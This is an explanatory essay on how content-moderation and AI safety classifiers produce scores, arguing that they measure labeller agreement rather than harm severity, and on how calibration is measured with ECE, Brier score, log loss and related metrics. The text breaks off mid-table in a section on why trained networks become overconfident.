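Bisharat and colleagues trained the same model to rate the severity of cyberbullying, once on majority labels and once on vote shares. They compared its outputs with the five workers' votes using the Brier score, a mean squared difference. The score was 0.294 after majority training and 0.155 after vote-share training. The best possible score is about 0.069 rather than 0, because five votes are only a sample of opinion. F1 against the majority label hardly changed, from 0.685 to 0.696, so a developer who checked only the decisions would have had little reason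 to prefer either model. Correcting the majority-trained model afterwards with a small formula fitted to vote shares lowered its Brier score to 0.144, so most of the gain didn't require retraining.

A classifier can learn what share of labellers would say yes to a message even if each training message gets only one vote. Cross-entropy against a target of 0.3 equals the average cross-entropy over ten separate labels, three of them yes. A service that can afford only one vote per message can therefore send each message to a randomly chosen labeller, as long as it has enough similar messages. If a service collects several votes and keeps only the majority label, it loses the information about how the votes split.

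Some safety classifiers already train on vote shares. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish-language filter trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category, such as hate or self-harm. For testing, its developers count a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators put it there, but they count the model's answer as yes if its score is at least 0.5. If 55% of annotators called a text hateful and the model returned exactly 0.55, the test would record a false alarm.

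## Does a higher score mean worse harm?

A score estimates how likely a yes label is, so it rises with severity only while greater severity makes a yes more likely. Once nearly every labeller says yes, it barely rises. In the earlier example, labellers with a spread of 1 said yes to messages above severity 5 on a scale of 10. Messages of severity 7, 9 and 10 then score 0.88, 0.98 and 0.99. Going from severity 4 to 5 adds 0.23 to the score, while going from 9 to 10 adds 0.01. When labellers agree more closely, the score separates severe messages even less, because it is already almost 1 at severity 7.

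The logit doesn't flatten in this way. With a spread of 1 it equals the severity minus 5, so it keeps growing by 1 per step. But it gives the severity correctly only if the labellers' errors follow the assumed curve far from the border, which is hard to check. Suppose that 2% of labels are slips, such as a click on the wrong button. No message can then score above 0.98, and a message of severity 10 gets a logit of about 3.6 instead of 5, which a reader would take for severity 8.6. Even without slips, about 18 of 1,000 messages of severity 9 would be labelled "no", compared with about 7 of 1,000 at severity 10, and the difference between their scores depends on those few labels.

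### Mild but certain, grave but unclear

The curve assumes that labellers find every message equally easy to judge. If they don't, a less severe message can score higher than a more severe one. For example, a plain insult of severity 6 that everyone recognises, with a spread of 0.25, would score 0.98. A veiled threat of severity 9 ("Your daughter walks home alone on Tuesdays, doesn't she?") that some labellers read as small talk, with a spread of 4, would score 0.73, so a moderator who reviews the highest scores first would see the insult before the threat.

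Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a service that rates text in categories such as toxic and violent, warns customers that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more severe harm. For example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the slashing more severe. A customer who wants to act on expected harm, the probability multiplied by the severity, needs a separate estimate of severity.

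### How Perspective and OpenAI describe their scores

Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, scores comments for toxicity. Google describes its probability scores as indicating "level of confidence in the attribute label". According to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that the training labels were vote shares, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic got the label 0.6. If the training worked, the score estimates what share of readers would find a comment toxic, not how toxic they would find it.

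Researchers disagree about whether the score from Jigsaw's Perspective API can be read as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of toxic output from language models, treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. One of their reasons is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. The two positions are closer than they look, because scores calibrated on such a dataset can be probabilities for data with the same mix, but few comment sections are half toxic.

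The labelling instructions make mild cases especially likely to score high. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let raters label a comment toxic on either ground alone, so plain rudeness was enough. Perspective also returns a separate score for "severe toxicity", but Jigsaw defines it in only one sentence and doesn't explain how it relates to the main score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

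OpenAI has changed how it describes the scores from its free moderation service. According to an older description, preserved in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced calibrated scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. In the current guide, OpenAI again describes the scores as "confidence" that the input contains content in a category, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the model changes. In the guide's sample result, a frame from a war film has a violence score above 0.8 because the picture plainly shows violence, even though it is only a film.

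None of these descriptions mentions severity. OpenAI handles it with extra categories, such as "harassment/threatening" beside "harassment" and "violence/graphic" beside "violence", each with its own score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model ranks cases in each category, measured by AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. AUPRC is 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.875 for violence and 0.822 for graphic violence. Part of the gap may arise because AUPRC tends to be lower for rarer categories. The document gives no figure for calibration.

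Software built on top of these services can end up treating confidence as risk. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library wraps OpenAI's service, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* defines the output as the highest score in any category, with the note "higher = riskier". An obvious insult that scores 0.95 for harassment therefore ranks as riskier than a message that scores 0.60 for threatening hate.

### Moving the line

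If scores measured severity, a service could switch from blocking all harmful messages to blocking only serious ones by raising its threshold. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested whether this works. Six trained annotators, helped by a language model, sorted 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers into five levels: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The researchers then tried three cutoffs between allowed and forbidden levels, and for each cutoff they used separate validation data to choose a new threshold for each guard model. They trained their own model, also called FlexGuard, on severity scores from 0 to 100 that a language model had assigned using a written rubric. The table gives F1 on the prompts. The last row follows from the make-up of the test set, in which half the prompts are benign and the other four levels are equally common.

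| Guard model | Only benign allowed | Benign and low allowed | Up to moderate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| A filter that flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

A high F1 is harder to reach as forbidden prompts become rarer, so some of the fall in each row is unrelated to severity. But FlexGuard lost 6 points under the same change, while Qwen3Guard lost 16 and WildGuard almost 20. On chatbot answers, Qwen3Guard instead did worst at the strictest line, scoring 69.2 against 81.2 and 79.5 at the looser ones. A yes/no guard seems to work best near the line used to label its training data.

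Ding and colleagues also trained the same base model in several ways. With plain safe/unsafe labels, its average F1 on prompts over the three lines was 64.3. Replacing the labels with random scores, low for safe examples and high for unsafe ones, gave 64.6. Rubric scores, adjusted to agree with the original yes/no labels, gave 77.9, and further training with a reward for accurate scores raised this to 81.8. F1 therefore improved substantially only when the continuous targets carried information about severity.

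### Building a scale from yes/no questions

Ordinal training adds information about severity by using labels with a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe, and it still uses cross-entropy. A model for five levels answers four yes/no questions, one for whether the case is above each of levels 1 to 4. It computes one number r for the case and learns a threshold b for each question, and its answer to each is a probability, the sigmoid of r - b. A case that labellers put at level 3 counts as a yes for the first two questions and a no for the last two. The sum of the four answers is the expected number of levels the case is above level 1, which needn't be a whole number.

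The table shows the benefit in the labeller-noise example by comparing the single border at severity 5 with four borders at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The spread is 1 throughout, and the four answers are averaged so that both columns run from 0 to 1.

| True severity | One question | Average of four questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

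The gap between the scores for severity 7 and severity 10 roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.23. The averaged score still flattens above the highest border, so a service that needs to tell the worst cases apart has to put a border among them.

### Medical images

Medical researchers tested this idea before it was applied to guard models. In *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023) trained networks on coarse severity classes and checked them against finer expert judgments not used in training. The labels were ordered classes and not purely binary, so the study is only indirect evidence about yes/no classifiers, though its ordinal models predict the answers to a set of yes/no questions like the ones above.

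They used three kinds of image. Photographs of premature babies' retinas were labelled normal, pre-plus or plus for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels that can cause blindness. Knee X-rays had five classes of osteoarthritis, and mammograms four classes of breast density. For the test, experts ranked 100 retinal photographs and 100 knee X-rays from least to most severe, and commercial software measured the density of 1,892 mammograms.

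The plain multi-class model gave each class its own probability. Its training penalty depended only on the probability it gave the right class, so the penalty was no larger for mistaking a normal eye for plus than for pre-plus. The researchers turned its output into a severity score by averaging the class numbers, weighted by their probabilities. They also trained versions with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction 50 times with a different random part of the network switched off each time, then averages the results. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and finer judgments, where 1 means both give the same order.

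| Images | Plain multi-class | Ordinal | Multi-class with dropout | Ordinal with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Knee | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Breast density | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Ordinal training clearly helped only on the retinal photographs, and even that gain is uncertain with 100 test images (the 95% margins are 0.07 for the plain model and 0.04 for the ordinal one). Dropout raised the correlation in all three tasks, and a plain model with dropout matched the ordinal one on the retinal photographs. However, dropout requires 50 predictions per image, compared with one for the ordinal model.

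The plain models' scores stayed nearly constant over stretches where the experts' ranking kept rising. Five experts had rated another set of retinal photographs from 1 to 9. The plain model scored most images rated 1 to 3 near the bottom of the scale, and its scores for images rated 4 ranged from 1 to 9. Hoebel and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for separating the classes and discourages scores in between.

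On the usual measure of how well a model ranks plus disease above the two milder classes, the plain model scored 0.98 and the ordinal model 0.99. A hospital that checked only this yes/no test would have found the models almost equally good, although one of them ordered patients by severity much better. One weakness of the study is that it treated the coarse training labels as correct, even though experts often disagree about cases near the class borders.

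### SafeAtlas-VL

The closest recent counterpart in AI safety is a set of guard models for conversations that include images, described in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained the models on 1.5 million images, user requests and chatbot answers, each labelled with one of five ordered levels. A small ordinal component answers the four yes/no questions and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers also spread each training label over neighbouring levels, because labels that put all their weight on one level can make the scores too extreme.

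On 5,000 held-out items, the largest model picked the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. The researchers also showed people 600 pairs of items and asked which was riskier, allowing ties. When the two scores differed by less than 5 points, people's choices matched the scores' order in 34.4% of pairs. The match rose to 52.5% for gaps of 5 to 15 points, 86.8% for 15 to 30 and 96.6% for 50 or more. A score of 74 rather than 71 is therefore very weak evidence that people would judge an item riskier.

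These results support the order of the scale as a whole, but the levels may not measure how serious the harm is. For requests and answers, Wang, Zhu and colleagues mapped each combination of verdicts from three existing guard models to a level. Items that all three labeled safe went into "safe core", items that all three labeled unsafe went into "unsafe core", and the rest went in between. To place the mixed verdicts, the researchers checked how often existing test sets labeled such items unsafe. For requests, the rate rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 96.5% at the highest. The scale therefore measures how certain it is that an item is unsafe. A mild insult that all three guards catch is placed at the top level, along with instructions for a bomb. The human comparisons don't show whether a higher score means worse harm either, since two items 50 points apart are usually a clearly unsafe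 one and a doubtful or safe one. A better test would ask people which of two clear violations is worse.

### If a service wants severity

A service can put severity into the labels by having staff place each message on an ordered scale, using a written rubric that describes how harmful the message is, not how unsure the rater is. Even the rubrics of Ding and colleagues, which cover the scope of the harm and how complete the action is, also cover how clear the intent is. Developers can then train an ordinal model and, as Hoebel and colleagues did, compare its scores with a finer human ranking. Using only confirmed violations in that comparison keeps the easy contrast between harmless and harmful messages from inflating the result.

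The alternative is to ask about severity separately. The decision models described earlier have a question type for degree, and some moderation services report a severity score. AssemblyAI, a company that transcribes and analyses speech, returns probabilities of low, medium and high severity for each sensitive topic in a recording. An interview about the entertainer Steve-O's alcoholism got 0.78 for high and 0.22 for medium. Averaging the severity levels, weighted by these probabilities, gives a number that a moderator can sort by.

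A service with a working yes/no filter can keep it. Staff can grade the severity of only the messages they have marked harmful, which are usually a small share of the traffic. A model trained on those grades should score only messages that are probably harmful, because it wasn't trained on harmless ones.

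## How is calibration checked?

Suppose the chat service checks its filter on 1,000 held-out messages and, to keep the counting simple, the filter returns only five different scores.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Share minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | -0.10 |
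| 0.95 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | -0.15 |

Only the messages at 0.50 match their score. Of every 100 messages at 0.95, about 5 should be harmless, and staff found 20.

The quickest check compares the sum of all the scores with the number of messages staff marked harmful. Both are 330 here (the scores add up to 25 + 37.5 + 50 + 75 + 142.5). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this mean calibration and rank it as the least strict of four levels. The filter passes even though its scores are wrong for four of the five groups, because it predicts 32.5 harmful messages too few at the low scores and 32.5 too many at the high ones. Matching totals are enough for a manager deciding how many moderators to hire. The check needs held-out messages, because logistic regression automatically matches these totals on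 its training data.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of messages that are harmful against the score. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This filter's points start above the diagonal on the left (a share of 0.10 at a score of 0.05), cross it in the middle and end below it on the right (a share of 0.80 at a score of 0.95). The line through them is flatter than the diagonal because the filter is overconfident, with low scores too low and high scores too high. An underconfident filter's line is steeper than the diagonal. If every point lies below the diagonal, the filter overstates the chance of harm at all scores. Van Calster and colleagues list this plot among the few that every study of a medical prediction model should report.

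Some points are more reliable than others, so the diagram usually comes with a bar chart of how many cases each one is based on. Even a perfectly calibrated filter would miss the diagonal a little by chance. In a group of n messages with score s, the share typically differs from s by about √(s(1 - s)/n). For the 150 messages at 0.25 this is 0.035, so chance could easily explain the gap of 0.05. For the 150 messages at 0.95 it is 0.018, and the gap is more than eight times as large.

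*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) draws this allowance as a consistency band around the diagonal, to show how far a calibrated forecast would stray by chance. For the filter, a 90% band would run from about 0.19 to 0.31 at a score of 0.25, which includes the observed frequency of 0.30, and from about 0.68 to 0.82 at a score of 0.75, which excludes the observed frequency of 0.65.

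Most filters give nearly every message its own score, such as 0.6173. The usual solution is to sort the messages into bins, for example ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. The resulting diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25, which they attributed to a bin with few forecasts.

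Their remedy is to set the bins from the data, using an algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of yes labels falls from one group to the next, until the shares never fall. In one set of forecasts for Niamey, the chance of rain was the share of 52 weather simulations that predicted it. The algorithm put all days on which 21 to 42 simulations predicted rain into a single group. The forecasts for those days ranged from 40% to 81%, but it rained on 48% of them. In the filter's table the shares already rise with the score, so the algorithm would merge nothing. The algorithm assumes that a higher score never means a lower risk. This is usually reasonable, but if the risk really did dip, the algorithm would smooth over the dip.

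### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between score and share, ignoring the sign and weighting each group by its size. For the filter it is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.065

so a score is off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

A constant score at the base rate is always calibrated, so if the base rate is 0.33, a program that returns 0.33 for every message has an ECE of 0. That is lower than the filter's ECE, even though the program can't rank messages at all. A low ECE therefore means little without evidence that the scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

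### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label, does reward separation. A harmful message at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025, a harmless one at 0.95 adds 0.9025, and the average over the whole table is 0.154. The program that always outputs 0.33 gets 0.221. Lower is better, so the miscalibrated filter has a better Brier score than the calibrated constant.

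The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221. It depends only on the messages and equals the score of the constant program. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of harmful messages and the base rate, which is 0.073 here. It measures how well the filter sorts messages into groups with different risks, so a larger value is better. Reliability is the average squared distance between score and share, 0.006. (The name is confusing, because a high reliability term means poor calibration.) The parts combine as

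0.006 - 0.073 + 0.221 = 0.154

Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 4% of the total. Replacing each score with its group's observed share would lower the Brier score only from 0.154 to 0.148. The effect is small because a prediction that misses the true risk by 0.1 raises the expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01, as Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. In a simulation with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, Hoessly compared perfect predictions with predictions that were off by up to 0.2 either way. Over repeated samples of 1,000 patients, the median scores were 0.167 and 0.179, and the ranges that held 95% of the results overlapped. If each set of predictions were scored on a different sample of that size, the worse set could therefore get the better score. Scoring both sets on the same patients removes most of this noise,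 because the same outcomes enter both scores.

The 0.167 also shows that perfect predictions don't score 0 unless every true risk is 0 or 1. Because uncertainty is such a large part of the total, Brier scores from different populations aren't comparable. Perfect predictions had a median score of 0.168 in one of Hoessly's simulated populations, while predictions that were 0.1 too high throughout had a median of 0.064 in another, where outcomes were easier to predict. On a service where 3% of messages are harmful, a program that always outputs 0.03 scores 0.029, which looks five times better than the filter in the table.

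Murphy's split is exact only when the scores take a few fixed values. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version that works for any scores and any proper scoring rule. They compute the penalty for the original scores, for the scores after correction with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, and for a constant prediction of the base rate. The original penalty minus the corrected one measures miscalibration, and the base rate's penalty minus the corrected one measures resolution.

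### Log loss

Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, computed on held-out messages. The filter's log loss is 0.498, compared with 0.634 for the constant program. Log loss splits in the same way as the Brier score.

| Part | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.221 | 0.634 |
| Resolution (subtract) | 0.073 | 0.171 |
| Reliability (add) | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Total | 0.154 | 0.498 |

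Miscalibration makes up 7% of the log loss, nearly twice its share of the Brier score, and the difference grows quickly when a filter is confidently wrong. If the filter had given 0.999 instead of 0.95 to the 150 messages in the top group, 30 of which were harmless, the Brier score would rise only from 0.154 to 0.157 and the ECE from 0.065 to 0.072, but the log loss would rise from 0.498 to 0.609. At 0.9999 the log loss would reach 0.678, worse than that of the program that doesn't read the messages. The log loss for a harmless message is 3.0 at a score of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999, whereas its squared error can never exceed 1.

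This makes log loss useful for checking a service that automatically deletes messages scoring above 0.999, because no moderator catches its mistakes. However, a few labels can dominate the result. If a filter returns exactly 0 for a message that staff marked harmful, the loss is infinite. Rounding alone can produce a 0, as when the Decisions API returned a probability of 0.0 for mammals in a photograph of pelicans. Evaluators therefore often raise any lower score to a minimum such as 0.0001, and the choice of minimum affects the average loss. A single wrong label on a confidently scored message can also change the average a lot.

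### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Both the Brier score and log loss mix calibration with separation, so researchers mostly report ECE to measure calibration alone. The filter's ECE of 0.065 was calculated from five exact scores. Grouping scores into bins can lower the ECE because errors of opposite sign cancel. With three bins for the same messages, below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.8 and above 0.8, the middle bin mixes scores that are too low with scores that are too high, and the ECE falls to 0.050. With one bin it is 0, because the scores add up to the number of yes labels. More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer messages in each bin, which can make the ECE too high.

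With few messages, even a perfectly calibrated filter has an ECE above 0. Chance moves each bin's share away from its score, and because ECE uses absolute differences, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated filter that returned the table's five scores in the same proportions would have an average ECE of about 0.018 on 1,000 messages and about 0.057 on 100. A measured ECE of 0.065 on 100 messages would therefore be almost no evidence of miscalibration.

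*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the bias in the version of ECE that averages squared gaps. Take a calibrated classifier whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, n test cases and K equal bins. Each bin holds about n/K cases, and the variance of a label around its score averages 1/6, so the squared gap in a bin averages about K/(6n) by chance alone. With 15 bins and 200 cases this is 0.0125, and its square root is 0.11, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to be off by about 11 percentage points. If an evaluator adds bins in proportion to the data, such as one for every 20 cases, the bias does not shrink as the test set grows.

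The 15 bins and 200 cases are realistic. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular setting. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases each time, and the standard ECE was systematically large. For ten real image classifiers, they also used each measure to choose among three methods for correcting the scores, and compared that choice with the one based on a more careful estimate of the true error. The choices matched for three of the ten models with the standard ECE, and for seven with their alternative, which puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while the shares still rise with the score.

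*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number of bins that minimises the bias. This number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it only doubles when there is eight times as much data.

*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error without the usual calculation. It fits a correction to the scores and measures on separate data how much the correction helps. A bad correction can only make the estimate too low, so noise no longer inflates it.

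Chatterjee and Barber's measure needs no bins. It sorts the cases by score, computes each case's gap (the label minus the score), and multiplies that gap by the next case's gap. Neighbouring cases have almost the same score. If the classifier is calibrated around that score, their gaps are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If the scores there are too high, both gaps tend to be negative, so the products tend to be positive. The average product approximates the squared form of ECE, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared value.

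The paper tested the new measure on four ready-made classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. The measure closely tracked the reference value for all four. The estimate from ten fixed bins was accurate for two classifiers but inconsistent for the others. Because nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, the reference was a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews. The paper's simulations, where the true error is known, gave the same ranking.

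### Forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%

ECE is also unstable: a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a rain forecast of 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The gaps are |0.5001 - 0| and |0.4999 - 1|, so the ECE is 0.5001, about as high as it can be for forecasts this close to 50%. If the forecaster rounds to whole percentages, each forecast moves by only 0.01 percentage points, but every forecast becomes 50%, it rains on half the days, and the ECE falls to 0.

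Researchers have proposed measures that change gradually. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated, which is 0.0001 for the rain forecast. It is closely related to the smooth calibration error, which is easier to compute. The smooth calibration error multiplies each forecast's gap by a weight between -1 and 1 and averages the results, using the weights that make the average as large as possible. The weights must vary slowly with the forecast, so two forecasts that differ by 0.0002 can have weights that differ by at most 0.0002. Without that limit, the largest average comes from giving positive gaps a weight of 1 and negative gaps a weight of -1, and it equals ECE. With the limit, the rain forecast's two opposite gaps nearly cancel, and the error is about 0.00005.

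For the filter in the table, the smooth calibration error is 0.026. The weights that maximize it fall steadily as the score rises, because the low scores are too low and the high ones too high. The ECE is 0.065, but the two measures are on different scales, so a developer who switches from ECE to the smooth error shouldn't report the drop as an improvement.

Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the rain forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. The ECE of 0.5 reflects how badly the forecast serves this decision, but the smooth measure does not.

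### Can one measure be both testable and useful?

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe the problem as a conflict between two requirements. A measure is testable if it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value guarantees that people who trust the scores make good decisions. ECE is actionable because, for any decision threshold, the loss from acting on the raw scores exceeds the loss under the best possible remapping by at most the ECE. But it isn't testable in general. The distance to calibration is testable but, as the umbrella example shows, not actionable.

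ECE doesn't meet the first requirement because almost every message has its own score, so the service has only one label per score. Suppose 0.6173 appears once, on a harmful message. The data can't show whether 62% or 100% of messages with that score would be harmful. Chatterjee and Barber show more precisely that for any estimator and any sample size, there is some population for which the estimate of squared ECE is off by at least 0.125 on average, if the scores include values around 0.5.

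Such populations are unusual because the true risk has to jump up and down between neighbouring scores. If the gap between risk and score varies only gradually, Chatterjee and Barber's measure approaches the squared ECE quickly as data accumulate. Developers have little reason to expect such jumps from an ordinary trained filter, so the result mostly limits what they can guarantee without assumptions.

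Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest difference, over all ranges of scores, between the predicted and actual number of harmful messages in a range, divided by the total number of messages. In the table, the difference is largest for the scores below 0.5 and the scores above it. Both are off by 32.5 messages in 1,000, so the error is 0.0325.

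This measure is testable and comes with a guarantee for decisions. On a scale where the losses from a missed harmful message and a false alarm add up to 1, the loss from acting on the raw scores at any threshold exceeds the loss under the best correction that keeps the scores in order by at most twice the error, here 0.065. The measure is testable because it considers only such corrections. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. However, their proven margin of error is wide, and the service would need about 200,000 labelled messages to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. The estimate's actual error is probably much smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst case.

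Hartline and colleagues instead add random noise to each forecast, so that forecasts with a small distance to calibration become safe to act on. With noise of about 0.01, the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% become nearly indistinguishable, and both groups of days get forecasts that are close to calibrated. If the original distance is ε, the ECE afterwards is at most a constant times √ε, and they prove that no method of this kind can do better in general. The square root can leave ordinary filters with a large ECE, since it turns a distance of 0.0001 into 0.01 but a distance of 0.04 into 0.2.

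*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the calibration decision loss as the most that people can lose by trusting miscalibrated scores, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no finite sample is enough to estimate this loss if any correction to the scores is allowed, or even if only gradual corrections are. The loss can be estimated if the corrections must preserve the order of the scores. This last result supports the compromise of Rossellini and colleagues and the common practice of correcting scores with rising curves.

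Order-preserving corrections miss some kinds of miscalibration, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a filter's score of 0.6 carries more risk than its score of 0.7, the correction has to change the order of the scores. But the example they give is overconfidence, which an order-preserving correction can fix, as changing 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.05 to 0.10 does in the table.

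Their solution keeps all corrections but changes how people use the scores. Users randomly round each score to one of the two nearest points on a grid, then act on the rounded number. A new measure based on this rule bounds the loss for every decision with limited payoffs. Its sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, compared with one over the cube root for ECE with well-chosen bins and one over the fourth root for a version of the smooth error that gives the same guarantee. Ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with 10,000 cases.

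A service with one fixed threshold can avoid most of this debate. It can compare the predicted and actual numbers of harmful messages on each side of the threshold, and look more closely at scores near it, where a small error can change the decision.

### How many labelled cases are enough?

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that small tests of calibration are unreliable. They took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed its predicted risks were exactly right, and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 patients deteriorating in each study. For patients with a predicted risk below 0.05, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 0.3, and for patients at 0.9 it ranged from about 0.6 to 1. A single study of this size could therefore make a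 perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

The number of cases with the rarer label matters more than the total number of test cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes that researchers often treat the number of yes cases as the effective sample size for yes/no outcomes. Suppose the true rate of some serious harm on the chat service is 1 in 1,000 messages. Among 10,000 randomly chosen messages, staff will find about 10 cases, give or take 3, because the count varies by roughly its square root. The measured rate will often be as low as 0.0007 or as high as 0.0013, so staff can't use this test to distinguish a filter whose scores average 0.001 from one that overstates the risk by 30%. Dividing the 10 cases among five score groups leaves about two per group, too few for a reliability diagram.

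The summary measures can still look excellent. On this service, a program that returns 0 for every message would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001, even though it misses every harmful message. Only its log loss, which would be infinite, would show the failure.

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 yes cases, and ideally 200 or more, based on repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large set of real patients. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, getting that many yes cases takes 100,000 to 200,000 random messages. Even with 100 cases, the measured rate typically varies by about 10% of its value. Riley and colleagues treat such rules as a starting point, because the precision also depends on how the scores are distributed. They recommend choosing the precision first,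 then calculating the sample size from the expected base rate and spread of scores.

The service can save work by labelling a larger fraction of the high-scoring messages than of the low-scoring ones and weighting the counts to correct for the difference. This allows a precise check of the high scores with a modest number of labels, but it helps much less with the low scores. If the filter correctly gives a group of messages a score of 0.0001, staff would have to label about a million of them to find 100 harmful ones.

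## Why do trained networks become overconfident?

If a filter is trained on ten similar messages, three of them marked harmful, minimizing cross-entropy gives all ten a score of 0.3 only if the filter can't tell them apart. A large network usually can, because each message has some detail of its own, such as a name or a spelling mistake. It can then score the three harmful messages near 1 and the seven harmless ones near 0. A new message of the same kind also tends to get a score near 0 or 1, depending on which details it shares with the training messages, although its chance of being harmful is still about 0.3.

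### How the logits grow

Once a network classifies every training message correctly, it can lower its training loss further by making its logits larger. Suppose a harmful training message has a logit of 3, which gives a score of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. Raising the logit to 6 moves the score to 0.998 and cuts the loss to 0.002. The same change would raise the loss from 3.05 to 6.00 if the label were no, but no training message is on the wrong side of the threshold any more. Doubling the weights in the last layer then doubles every logit, which lowers the training loss without changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is p - y, the score minus the label. It shrinks as the score approaches the label but never reaches zero, so the logits keep growing for as long as training lasts, though more and more slowly.

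The network still makes mistakes on new messages. The table shows a filter that classifies every training message correctly but gets 10% of new ones wrong, first when all its logits are 3 or -3 and then after they have doubled.

| | Logits of ±3 | Logits of ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that a decision is right | 0.953 | 0.998 |
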